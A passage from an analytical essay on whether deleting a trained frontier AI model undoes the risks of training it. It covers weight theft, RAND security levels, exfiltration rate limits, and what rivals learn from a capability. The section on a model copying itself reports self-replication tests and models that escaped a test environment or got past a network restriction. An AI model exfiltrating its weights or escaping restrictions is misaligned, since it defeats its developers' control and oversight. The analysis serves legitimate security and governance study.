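To see how R might compare with these limits, split it into two parts. Let 15 stand for wasted computing time, whatever rivals do in response and any harm from internal use. The rest comes from theft. If thieves succeed at a steady rate of λ a year and the developer keeps the model for T years before deleting it, the chance of a theft in that time is 1 − exp(−λT). Let a theft cost 1,000. Then

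R = 15 + 1,000 × (1 − exp(−λT)).

With λ = 0.04, or roughly a 4% chance of theft each year, the results are as follows.

| Time before deletion | Chance of theft | Residual loss R | Value of training now | Value of waiting, if it reveals the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15 | 77 | 72 |
| 6 months | 2.0% | 35 | 73 | 72 |
| 1 year | 3.9% | 54 | 69 | 72 |
| 2 years | 7.7% | 92 | 62 | 72 |

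If the developer could learn the answer by waiting, it should train now only if it would find the fault and delete the model within about seven and a half months. If only training can reveal the answer, two years of exposure is still acceptable, since 92 is far below 400.

The same arithmetic applies to a delay that improves security but from which the developer learns nothing about the model. The delay causes an average loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it has to reduce R by more than 40 to be worthwhile. If a developer would need two years to notice a fault, cutting the yearly rate of theft from 0.04 to 0.01 would lower R from 92 to 35, which is enough to justify the delay. Halving the rate would lower R only to 54, which is slightly too small a reduction. A delay of six weeks would presumably cause a loss much smaller than 10, though, so a smaller improvement in security would justify it.

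### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that somebody notices the fault. Suppose staff sometimes miss it and keep using the model, which eventually causes a harm of 1,000. With R at 35, a developer that could have learned the answer by waiting should train now only if it would miss a fault about 0.5% of the time or less. If only training can reveal the answer, that limit rises to 38%. Pachocki expects the usual methods of checking for such faults to get worse as models improve.

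The example also assumes that the developer deletes the model as soon as it finds the fault. Every month of hesitation adds to T.

Some of the example's simplifications make training look more reversible than it is. The example counts theft only when the model proves unacceptable, but a thief can also do harm with a model that is acceptable in its owner's hands, and the owner will keep such a model for longer. The 15 for internal use and rivals is fixed, though a model used inside a company for two years will have far more lasting effects than one used for a week. The example also holds the rate of theft constant, though a more capable model would surely attract more determined thieves.

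The result also depends on who does the calculation, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the developer. If the developer counted only a tenth of the harm, R after two years would be about 23 instead of 92, and it would train now in cases where everyone else would prefer it to wait. This is a good reason for an outside body to make or at least check the calculation.

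### Can anyone know the numbers?

People on both sides of the earlier argument can object that the figures are invented. Lowering q, the chance that the next abilities will be unacceptable, from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the limit from 40 to 190, while raising q to 0.5 lowers the limit to 10. A residual loss of 35 is therefore acceptable if q is 0.05 and much too large if q is 0.5, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between these estimates. Pachocki doesn't know what the next abilities will be, so he can hardly know how likely they are to be unacceptable.

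Supporters of the release view will say that guesswork is a poor reason to delay a useful model, and that the higher limit applies because tests need a trained model. Supporters of a cap will answer that the loss from a theft, or from a fault that nobody notices, might be far more than 1,000. If the loss from a theft were 100,000, six months of exposure would put R at about 2,000, and the developer should never train the model. This is why people who think extinction is a real possibility find so little use in the idea of "reversible enough".

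The objection is right that a developer can't use this formula to justify its next run, because the formula can't show that the run is safe. In 2024, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. The example is more useful for comparing safeguards. Finding faults sooner and making theft harder both reduce R whatever the true figures are, and a company can do both without knowing the value of q.

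### Whether the conditions survive competition

The other objection is that a developer will drop its conditions once they become burdensome. Critics can point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie the company's safeguards to the capability of its models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

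Suppose, in the worked example, that rivals don't wait, so a delayed model is worth only 50 instead of 90. The gain from speed rises to 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the developer should now train at once if R is below 200, where the limit used to be 40. The model is as dangerous as before, but competition has made waiting less valuable, so a company that follows the calculation correctly can accept five times the residual loss.

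Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, NDTV reports. It also told them that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by thezvi). Investors could reasonably conclude that the essay did not commit the company to anything, although a prospectus is a cautious legal document and the company did delay its next model by at least six weeks.

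In September 2026 OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past a network restriction, according to IT之家. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In an essay by its chief scientist that month, the company had said it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though OpenAI itself judges when that is needed.

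These pauses are decent evidence that the companies will give up days or weeks for safety, but not that either would give up the year that a hard alignment problem might take to solve. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Shared rules could ease the pressure, because a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on such standards but don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei thinks voluntary promises are too weak, because a single company that breaks its promise can endanger the public, InfoCom reports. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. Under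 the law he proposes, somebody would still have to decide how long companies wait and how strong the safeguards must be, and companies in a race would have an incentive to argue for shorter waits and weaker safeguards.

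## Whether a copy can leave before the model is deleted

A single theft of the weights can make the decision to train a model irreversible, because deletion removes the model only from machines the developer controls. A thief has no reason to delete the stolen copy and can make more, so even an arrest might not recover them all.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, someone who steals a model's weights needs only two other things to run it: chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its processing units), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. Building an equivalent model from scratch would require the data, the methods and the computing power to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

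The risk of theft begins before training ends. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to guard weights, and one of them is training. A checkpoint becomes worth stealing once it is better than any model the thief could download for free, because the thief can do the post-training.

A rule of thumb from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough idea of how early a checkpoint might be worth stealing. It counts each tenfold increase in pretraining computation as 1 unit of effective scale, and each tenfold increase in the computation used per answer as 0.7. A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining has had half the computation, so it is 0.3 units behind the finished base model. A thief could make up the difference by using about 2.7 times as much computation on each answer. The rule is crude, and a checkpoint saved mid-run usually performs somewhat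 worse than its share of the computation implies. Still, in a 47-day pretraining run like Olmo 3's, the developer would have had a checkpoint well worth guarding more than three weeks before pretraining ended.

The period of exposure therefore runs from the first checkpoint worth stealing until the last copy is deleted. A company that starts counting when training finishes will understate its length.

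### Who might take one

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at the leading AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each.

| Security level | Attackers that it should usually stop |
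|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

Protection against insiders starts only at the third security level, SL3. A company at SL2 has guards and encryption but isn't trying to stop its own staff from stealing the weights, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for such a company. To reach SL3, it has to give fewer people access to the weights and make those who keep access work through software that makes copying difficult. This slows research, which may be why some companies put it off.

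The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states. A state can spend years building tools and then use them on many targets, so one more target adds little to its costs. RAND mostly considered foreign states working in secret, and warned that a company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government was willing to act against it.

RAND's ratings estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a leading developer will attract a lot of attempts. Suppose 50 groups try independently and each has a 1% chance. At least one of them would succeed about 40% of the time. (These figures are only illustrative.)

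### How secure the developers are

Companies have said little in public about which of these levels they have reached. In the talk *Security*, given some time after the RAND report came out, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, designed to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. It did not claim that the standard would stop the most capable states. NDTV reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a delay to pretraining to improve defences against theft, so the company presumably thought those defences were not yet good enough for its next model.

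If Thiergart was right, a determined state could probably have stolen a leading model when she spoke, and so could an employee at some companies. But this is one person's estimate, and the companies have since done a good deal to improve security, such as disconnecting training clusters from the internet. Outsiders have no good way to tell what level of security these measures provide.

Known thefts are also a poor guide. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. No developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights since then.

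Seeing no sign of theft is only mildly reassuring. According to RAND, the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep quiet and go on using it. If a company deletes a model after six months and has detected no theft, one may still have happened.

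### A model that copies itself

The model itself may also take the copy. Like an employee, a capable model in internal use may have permission to run code and move files, and it can work all night. RAND designed its security levels to counter human attackers, but the defences it recommends against insiders should help here too, particularly those that keep anyone from reading the weights directly.

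In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this danger. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The Institute tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. Models could copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The Institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

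That conclusion is less reassuring now, because developers have since trained far stronger models. But the tests took the parts one at a time, and a model that can do each part may still fail to put them together. The set-ups were also simpler than a leading company's defences ought to be, so success on the tests doesn't show that a model could get its own weights out of a real company.

More recent evidence concerns only one of the barriers. In July 2026, OpenAI models, two of them unreleased, got out of a testing environment and reached outside systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The article doesn't mention the models copying their weights. A model can have internet access without access to its own files, and a well-run company would keep the two kinds of access separate.

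A model that copied itself would still need somewhere to run. The leading models take up terabytes and need many expensive chips, which somebody has to own or rent, so a running copy might be fairly conspicuous. An unused copy on a disk would be much harder to find. It could do no harm until somebody ran it, but the developer could no longer claim to have deleted the model.

### Taking the answers or the methods

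A thief can get part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model to imitate its answers. Keeping a model unreleased protects it mainly against this kind of copying, because outsiders can put millions of questions to a model that a company sells, but only staff can question one in internal use.

But staff save what the model writes, and as few as 1,000 examples can be enough to train an imitation. At 2,000 words each, they would take up about 12 megabytes, while a two-terabyte file of weights is more than 150,000 times larger. Anyone with access to the company's stored conversations could send that much out in an email. The imitation would be weaker than the original, perhaps much weaker.

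The training methods may be worth more than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one ready-to-use model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Somebody who had stolen this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their later models much more useful.

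Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most important are simple enough to explain in a phone call. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that employees talking too freely, for instance at conferences, were a major risk.

The decision to train causes only part of this loss, because most of the methods exist before the run starts, and a spy could steal them even if the company never trained the model. The run adds knowledge of which methods work at full scale and with what settings. A thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use any of this, or a buyer who has them.

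### Whether stolen weights are worth less than they were

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the theft of weights may matter less than people assume. He wrote this when larger pretraining runs were reportedly giving disappointing results and OpenAI's o1 model did better the longer it reasoned before answering. If training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 and companies instead use 100 times as much computation on each answer, a thief who takes the weights saves only the cost of training a model of GPT-4's size, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and that would be most of the total cost for anyone who used it as heavily as its owner does.

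The theft of a model is permanent, but the thief's advantage shrinks as matching the model gets cheaper. If that cost falls fourfold each year, a model that took $200 million to train could be matched for about $12.5 million two years later, and many people could have one like it without stealing anything. Two years is still a long time to have a dangerous ability before other people have defences against it.

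The computation needed for each answer is much less protection against a thief than it seems, because it mainly limits how many answers the thief can produce. A thief with 1% of the owner's computing power can take on 1% as many tasks and give each one as much computation as the owner does, with no loss of quality. If the thief instead took on as many tasks as the owner, each would get a hundredth of the computation, which by Ord's rule is like using a model with about a twenty-fifth of the pretraining. When discussing regulation, Ord himself worries that somebody could use an enormous amount of computation on a few important tasks.

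Running a copy of a model for a few tasks needn't cost much. RAND put the price of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 1,000 answers of a million tokens each would cost less than $5,000. A criminal gang could afford that even if a newer model were ten times as expensive to run.

The cost is hardly an obstacle for states with large computing clusters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek, a single Chinese company, had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. A government that could ask such a company to run a stolen model could use it widely, though perhaps less widely than its American owner. So Ord's argument is weakest when applied to states, which are also the hardest attackers to keep out. It works better for a small group that wants to run a stolen model as a business, and for a runaway model that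 has to find its own chips.

His scenario has also been only partly accurate. OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, much as he would have expected, but a later model scored far better, so progress in pretraining seems to have resumed.

Companies can also use the extra computation during training, which Ord treats as a separate case. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A network suggested moves, and a search procedure consulted it thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The search played better than the network alone but was slow and needed much more computation. DeepMind therefore trained the network to predict what the search would choose, then repeated the process with the improved network. Each round put some of the benefit of the search into the weights, where using it took little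 computation. If AI companies do this with language models, a thief who takes the weights gets the results of that computation without having to repeat it. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, which also changes the weights, so a leading model's weights are probably still well worth stealing.

### Showing that no copy left

To show that no copy of a model survived deletion, a developer would need evidence from before the training run as well as after it. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator verify the agreed security measures before authorising training. This timing is right, because an inspector who arrives once the model exists can't tell whether someone has already copied an early checkpoint.

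Inspectors also need enough access to check what the company tells them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for outside audits, which would cover theft and internal use as well as released products. The best current practice reaches only the first level, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so one inspection before a two-month run would not be enough.

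Even a perfect audit of this kind could establish only that the company honestly believes nobody stole the model, and the company might be wrong.

A verified count of copies would let an outside auditor confirm that the developer had erased every copy it knew about. The developer would record every copy from the first useful checkpoint onwards, including backups and the versions that researchers use, and the auditor would check this record against the machines. RAND recommends keeping weights on a limited number of monitored systems, partly because other protections depend on it. The count would not include a copy on a machine that nobody had listed, and RAND describes forgotten copies with weaker protection as one route to theft.

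The most promising evidence may come from the size of the file. RAND's measures for SL4 include a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If the limit is low enough and the developer deletes the model soon enough, a full copy won't have had time to get out that way. The minimum time is the file size divided by the permitted rate. The table gives illustrative figures for a two-terabyte model, and for the same model if a thief could compress it to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely.

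| Permitted rate | Time for the full file | Time for the compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days |

With the strictest of these limits, a developer that deleted the model within 58 days of its first useful checkpoint could show that no complete copy had left through that connection, without needing to know who had tried to take one. This is much stronger evidence than a log with nothing suspicious in it, and the 58-day limit gives the developer a reason to decide quickly.

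However, the limit must have covered every connection from the start. It also wouldn't stop a person from walking out with a disk, so the developer would need guards and searches too. The limit restricts ordinary work as well. A hundred kilobytes a second is roughly 25,000 tokens a second, which would be plenty for a small team of testers but probably not for a large company that used the model for most of its programming. A developer could therefore give this sort of proof most easily for a model it had tested briefly and hardly used. Even then, the proof would cover only the weights, since 12 megabytes of saved answers could leave through the same connection in two minutes.

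## What rivals learn and do once the model has existed

Even if a developer kept every copy of the weights on its own machines and then erased them all, its rivals would still know that somebody had built a model with a certain ability. That knowledge may lead a rival to start a project it would otherwise have left alone, and the rival has little reason to stop when it hears that the first model is gone. Knowing that the model existed is much less useful than knowing the methods, which a spy might steal, and it doesn't give anyone a model to run.

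The general idea comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Sometimes the dangerous information is detailed, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But sometimes an idea alone is enough, because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. For example, merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed.

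Bostrom also describes an attention hazard. An adversary could try countless ways of doing harm and doesn't know which will work, so pointing to a promising one can add to the risk even if the idea is already public. Bostrom catalogues information hazards but deliberately leaves open how common or serious they are.

### How a success changes a rival's decision

A rival considering an expensive training run has at least two doubts. The capability may be out of everyone's reach at that price, and even if it isn't, the rival's own team may fail. If f is the chance that the capability is achievable and s is the chance that the rival would then succeed, its overall chance of success is f × s. Reliable news that another company has succeeded raises f to 1, or close to it, but leaves s roughly the same.

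Suppose the run costs 20 and a successful model would be worth 100 to the rival. The run is worth starting only if f × s is above 0.2. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| The rival's position | Expected value before the news | Expected value after | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled team, surprising result (f = 0.3, s = 0.5) | 15 | 50 | Starts a run it would have skipped |
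| Skilled team, expected result (f = 0.95, s = 0.5) | 47.5 | 50 | Starts a run, as it would have anyway |
| Weak team, surprising result (f = 0.3, s = 0.1) | 3 | 10 | Stays out, as before |

If the first company deletes its model, its rivals still know that such a model can be built. This news makes the most difference to a skilled competitor that had doubted whether anyone could build one.

A success can also raise s because a rival team that learns which general approach worked can drop the others. It can then be easier for people at the rival company to get funding. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, points out that belief in a technology's future encourages inventors to work on it, investors to fund it and customers to adopt it, which all make success more likely. His example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number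 of components on a chip, which came true partly because companies planned around it. MacKenzie adds that plenty of confident expectations have still failed. But a manager asking for a large budget is in a better position if a competitor's model already works.

### GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed, and drew on consultations with about 30 experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta, which set out to copy GPT-3 as closely as possible, published its version 23 months after the paper.

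According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve as they get bigger. Across all the cases, publicity about what GPT-3 could do seems to have sped up other developers more than anything else, including free computing power and open-source tools.

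In the terms of the example, DeepMind had a high s and a low f. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, was in the opposite position. It knew GPT-3 was possible, and OpenAI had published the model's design and settings, but the group still had not matched it when the study came out. For developers in general, the biggest obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by finding people with the right experience.

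Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have discovered a model as capable as GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, about six months later, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. Nobody can take back the knowledge, but if others would have had it in six months anyway, the residual loss is only the harm from their having it six months early. That harm may still be serious if people needed those months to prepare. It would be far larger for a capability that nobody else would have tried to build for decades.

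Many of the study's estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, as its author acknowledges, and all its cases come from one narrow field.

In a later case, a rival caught up faster, in a little over four months. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The company showed that results improved with more of this training, but it published little about the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, a model of roughly similar ability, in January 2025. Knowing that the approach worked may have been a good part of what a skilled team needed. However, DeepSeek had already described the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

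### What a lag leaves open

Rivals may have started work before they heard the news, as DeepSeek's earlier paper suggests, so such a lag isn't necessarily the time they took to act on it. To know what difference the news made, we would have to know when they would have succeeded without it, which nobody can observe.

Publication dates can make rivals seem slower to catch up than they were, because a rival may finish a model long before publishing it. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish it until December 2021, so outsiders at the time would have measured a lag of 19 months when the actual lag was seven.

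An extreme example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with an unreleased version of Claude. Hours later a Stanford mathematician announced a second proof, a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Masullo had worked without AI and had shared his draft months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. The announcement dates alone would wrongly suggest that a rival had caught up within hours.

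When rivals match a new model after a short lag, they may have copied it quickly, or they may have been close to matching it already. If they copied it, deleting the model can't undo that effect of training it. If they were already close, training it changed little, but deleting it won't stop them from developing the capability either.

### Whether a capability can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the common claim that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb is largely wrong. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which they get only through practice or from someone who already has it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. If bomb design depends on this kind of skill, and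 the designers die without training successors, the skill is lost. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to go through something like the original invention.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) gives some of the evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The delay was partly because it had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Britain also took longer to copy the bomb than the original project had taken, although several British scientists had worked on that project. Decades later, American designers had computer programs of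 up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgement.

This is good evidence that people can easily lose the knowledge of how to build something, but it has little bearing on their knowledge that it can be built, which would survive. Both countries knew that a bomb would work, and both persisted through years of difficulty and succeeded.

The skill is probably less fragile in AI, because developers write much of the method as code. Teams that run the same training code on the same data and chips should get very similar models, even though teams that machine a bomb part from the same drawing may get different results. Some tacit skill is still needed, for instance to notice that a large training run is going wrong and work out why. Rethink Priorities estimated that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a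 billion weights or more.

But that is not much experience, and other people's code can replace some of it. By the study's rough estimates, the lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. The computing cost of the final training run also fell, from about $12 million for GPT-3 to about $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later, partly because of better chips.

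MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only if people everywhere stopped designing them for long enough that the experienced designers were gone. A company that deletes one model while its competitors keep training others falls far short of this. A worldwide cap on training, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would come closer, since nobody could practise on very large runs. Even then, people would maintain many of the skills by working on small models, and the stored code would remain.

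### Competitive anchoring

Once a capability is known to exist, rivals that lack it can also be at a disadvantage. Competitive anchoring occurs when a capability known to exist becomes the level that rivals, customers and investors expect. A company's best model that looked impressive in August may seem second-rate by October, even though it hasn't changed. If the first developer then deletes its own model, customers will probably still expect something as good.

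We can look for this in several announcements from the autumn of 2026, when companies reported results from models that nobody outside could use. In September OpenAI said that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It said it had started work on the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rivals were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and check it.

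OpenAI here committed a lot of money based on a rumour, before its rivals had published anything. The rumour may not have been all it had, though. Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI also had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. And OpenAI ran a model it already had, so the episode shows that a rumour influenced how a company used its model, not that it led the company to train a new one.

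On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased and unnamed model had largely written. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. A competitor can use these figures to judge what similar results would cost. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it is working to release the model but has given no date. Customers therefore know about a capability they can't yet buy. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the results could also help OpenAI with investors before its planned stock market launch, by making its models seem closer to matching people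 at almost everything.

Anthropic's Riemann proof came six weeks later. There is little evidence that the two companies were racing, although OpenAI's October collection had included a claimed partial result on the same problem. Anthropic had already said in August that it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Alpöge does credit OpenAI with influencing him on the other problem, Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports him writing that OpenAI's earlier work showed him the problem "was going to fall". In effect, his estimate of f had gone up. He published the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, called the timing "horrible" and denied a cynical explanation. If Anthropic had wanted to sell its new shares for more, it would presumably have published the proof before the sale.

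These cases are fairly good evidence that news of a capability affects which problems companies work on, but they don't show that any company started or enlarged a training run because of such news. OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing hard and would have trained new models anyway.

Bostrom uses military research to illustrate how this kind of competition can hurt the leader. Suppose a country can't keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If it develops new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a leader might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. But he allows that a leader may sometimes be right to hurry, if it can keep making discoveries faster than the old ones leak.

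### How far others have checked the results

The Riemann proof has the better evidence. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The day after he released it, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines without errors, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Experts had already vetted that statement.

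The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the wider version Alpöge says his method also proves. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

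OpenAI's collection is much more mixed. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

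A rival can't tell from checking a proof how much the model did by itself. OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, which was to adapt a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Claude then worked out crucial steps that he says he doesn't fully follow. So a rival can be sure that an expert working with such a model can produce this kind of proof, but less sure what the model could do alone.

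Still, a formal proof is an unusually convincing demonstration because anyone can check it without trusting Anthropic. The proof contains neither the model's weights nor its training method. If Anthropic erased that version of Claude, other people would still have copies of the 17 million lines, and its rivals would still know that a model can help produce them.

### Surprising and expected results

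Rivals learn less from a success they already expected. GPT-3 made such a difference because DeepMind and Google had not been convinced that scaling would work. Once they were convinced, they roughly expected a bigger and better model, so seeing one gave them little reason to change their plans. OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly predicted further large changes in capability as perplexity falls. A competitor who believes him already has a reason to train a more capable model, whether or not OpenAI trains one first.

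When everyone expects a training run to succeed, rivals learn more from a failure than from a success. They might cut their budgets, for example, if a leading company spent a fortune on a larger model and got no improvement. But when rivals doubt that a run will work, a success will lead some of them to start runs of their own, while a failure will leave their views unchanged. In this respect, training a model that everyone expected does little harm that deleting it wouldn't undo.

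But a developer often can't tell in advance which kind of model it will get. Forecasts predict particular skills poorly, so a model could match the forecast trend and still do something nobody predicted. In August Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but by late November it had one.

The case for training a model to find out what it can do is strongest when nobody can predict the answer, but that is also when rivals would learn the most from a success. The allowance for rivals, which was fixed in the earlier worked example, should therefore be larger for models whose abilities are harder to predict.

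### The disclosure problem

A developer could avoid much of this loss by keeping quiet about the model. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. It thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models.

Secrets of this kind tend to get out, though. OpenAI heard about its rivals' work on Navier–Stokes before they published it, and unnamed sources told Mills about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an obvious attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable.

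Secrecy also conflicts with oversight. Inspectors can't check the security of a training run they haven't heard of. If a company later says it has deleted a model, outsiders who never knew about the model have no record of its copies to check the claim against. But if a company announces that it deleted a model because the model could break into banks, every competitor learns that such a model can be built. If it gives no reason, the public can't judge whether it deleted enough.

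One compromise is to tell inspectors much more than the public, and earlier. The developer would show inspectors its plans, test results and register of copies in confidence. The public would learn that a run had taken place and that an inspector had confirmed the deletion, but would get details of the model's abilities only later. If rivals would reach the same capability within six months anyway, delaying those details by six months removes most of the harm from publishing them. The right delay would be hard to choose, given the range of 1 to 18 months for GPT-3.

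The developer can also make later changes to its register of copies detectable without revealing the register. Each day it publishes a cryptographic hash of the register, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the register. If the method is well designed, outsiders learn practically nothing about the register from the code. An auditor who later receives the register can recompute the codes and confirm that nobody has rewritten it since they were published, but not that it was complete to begin with.

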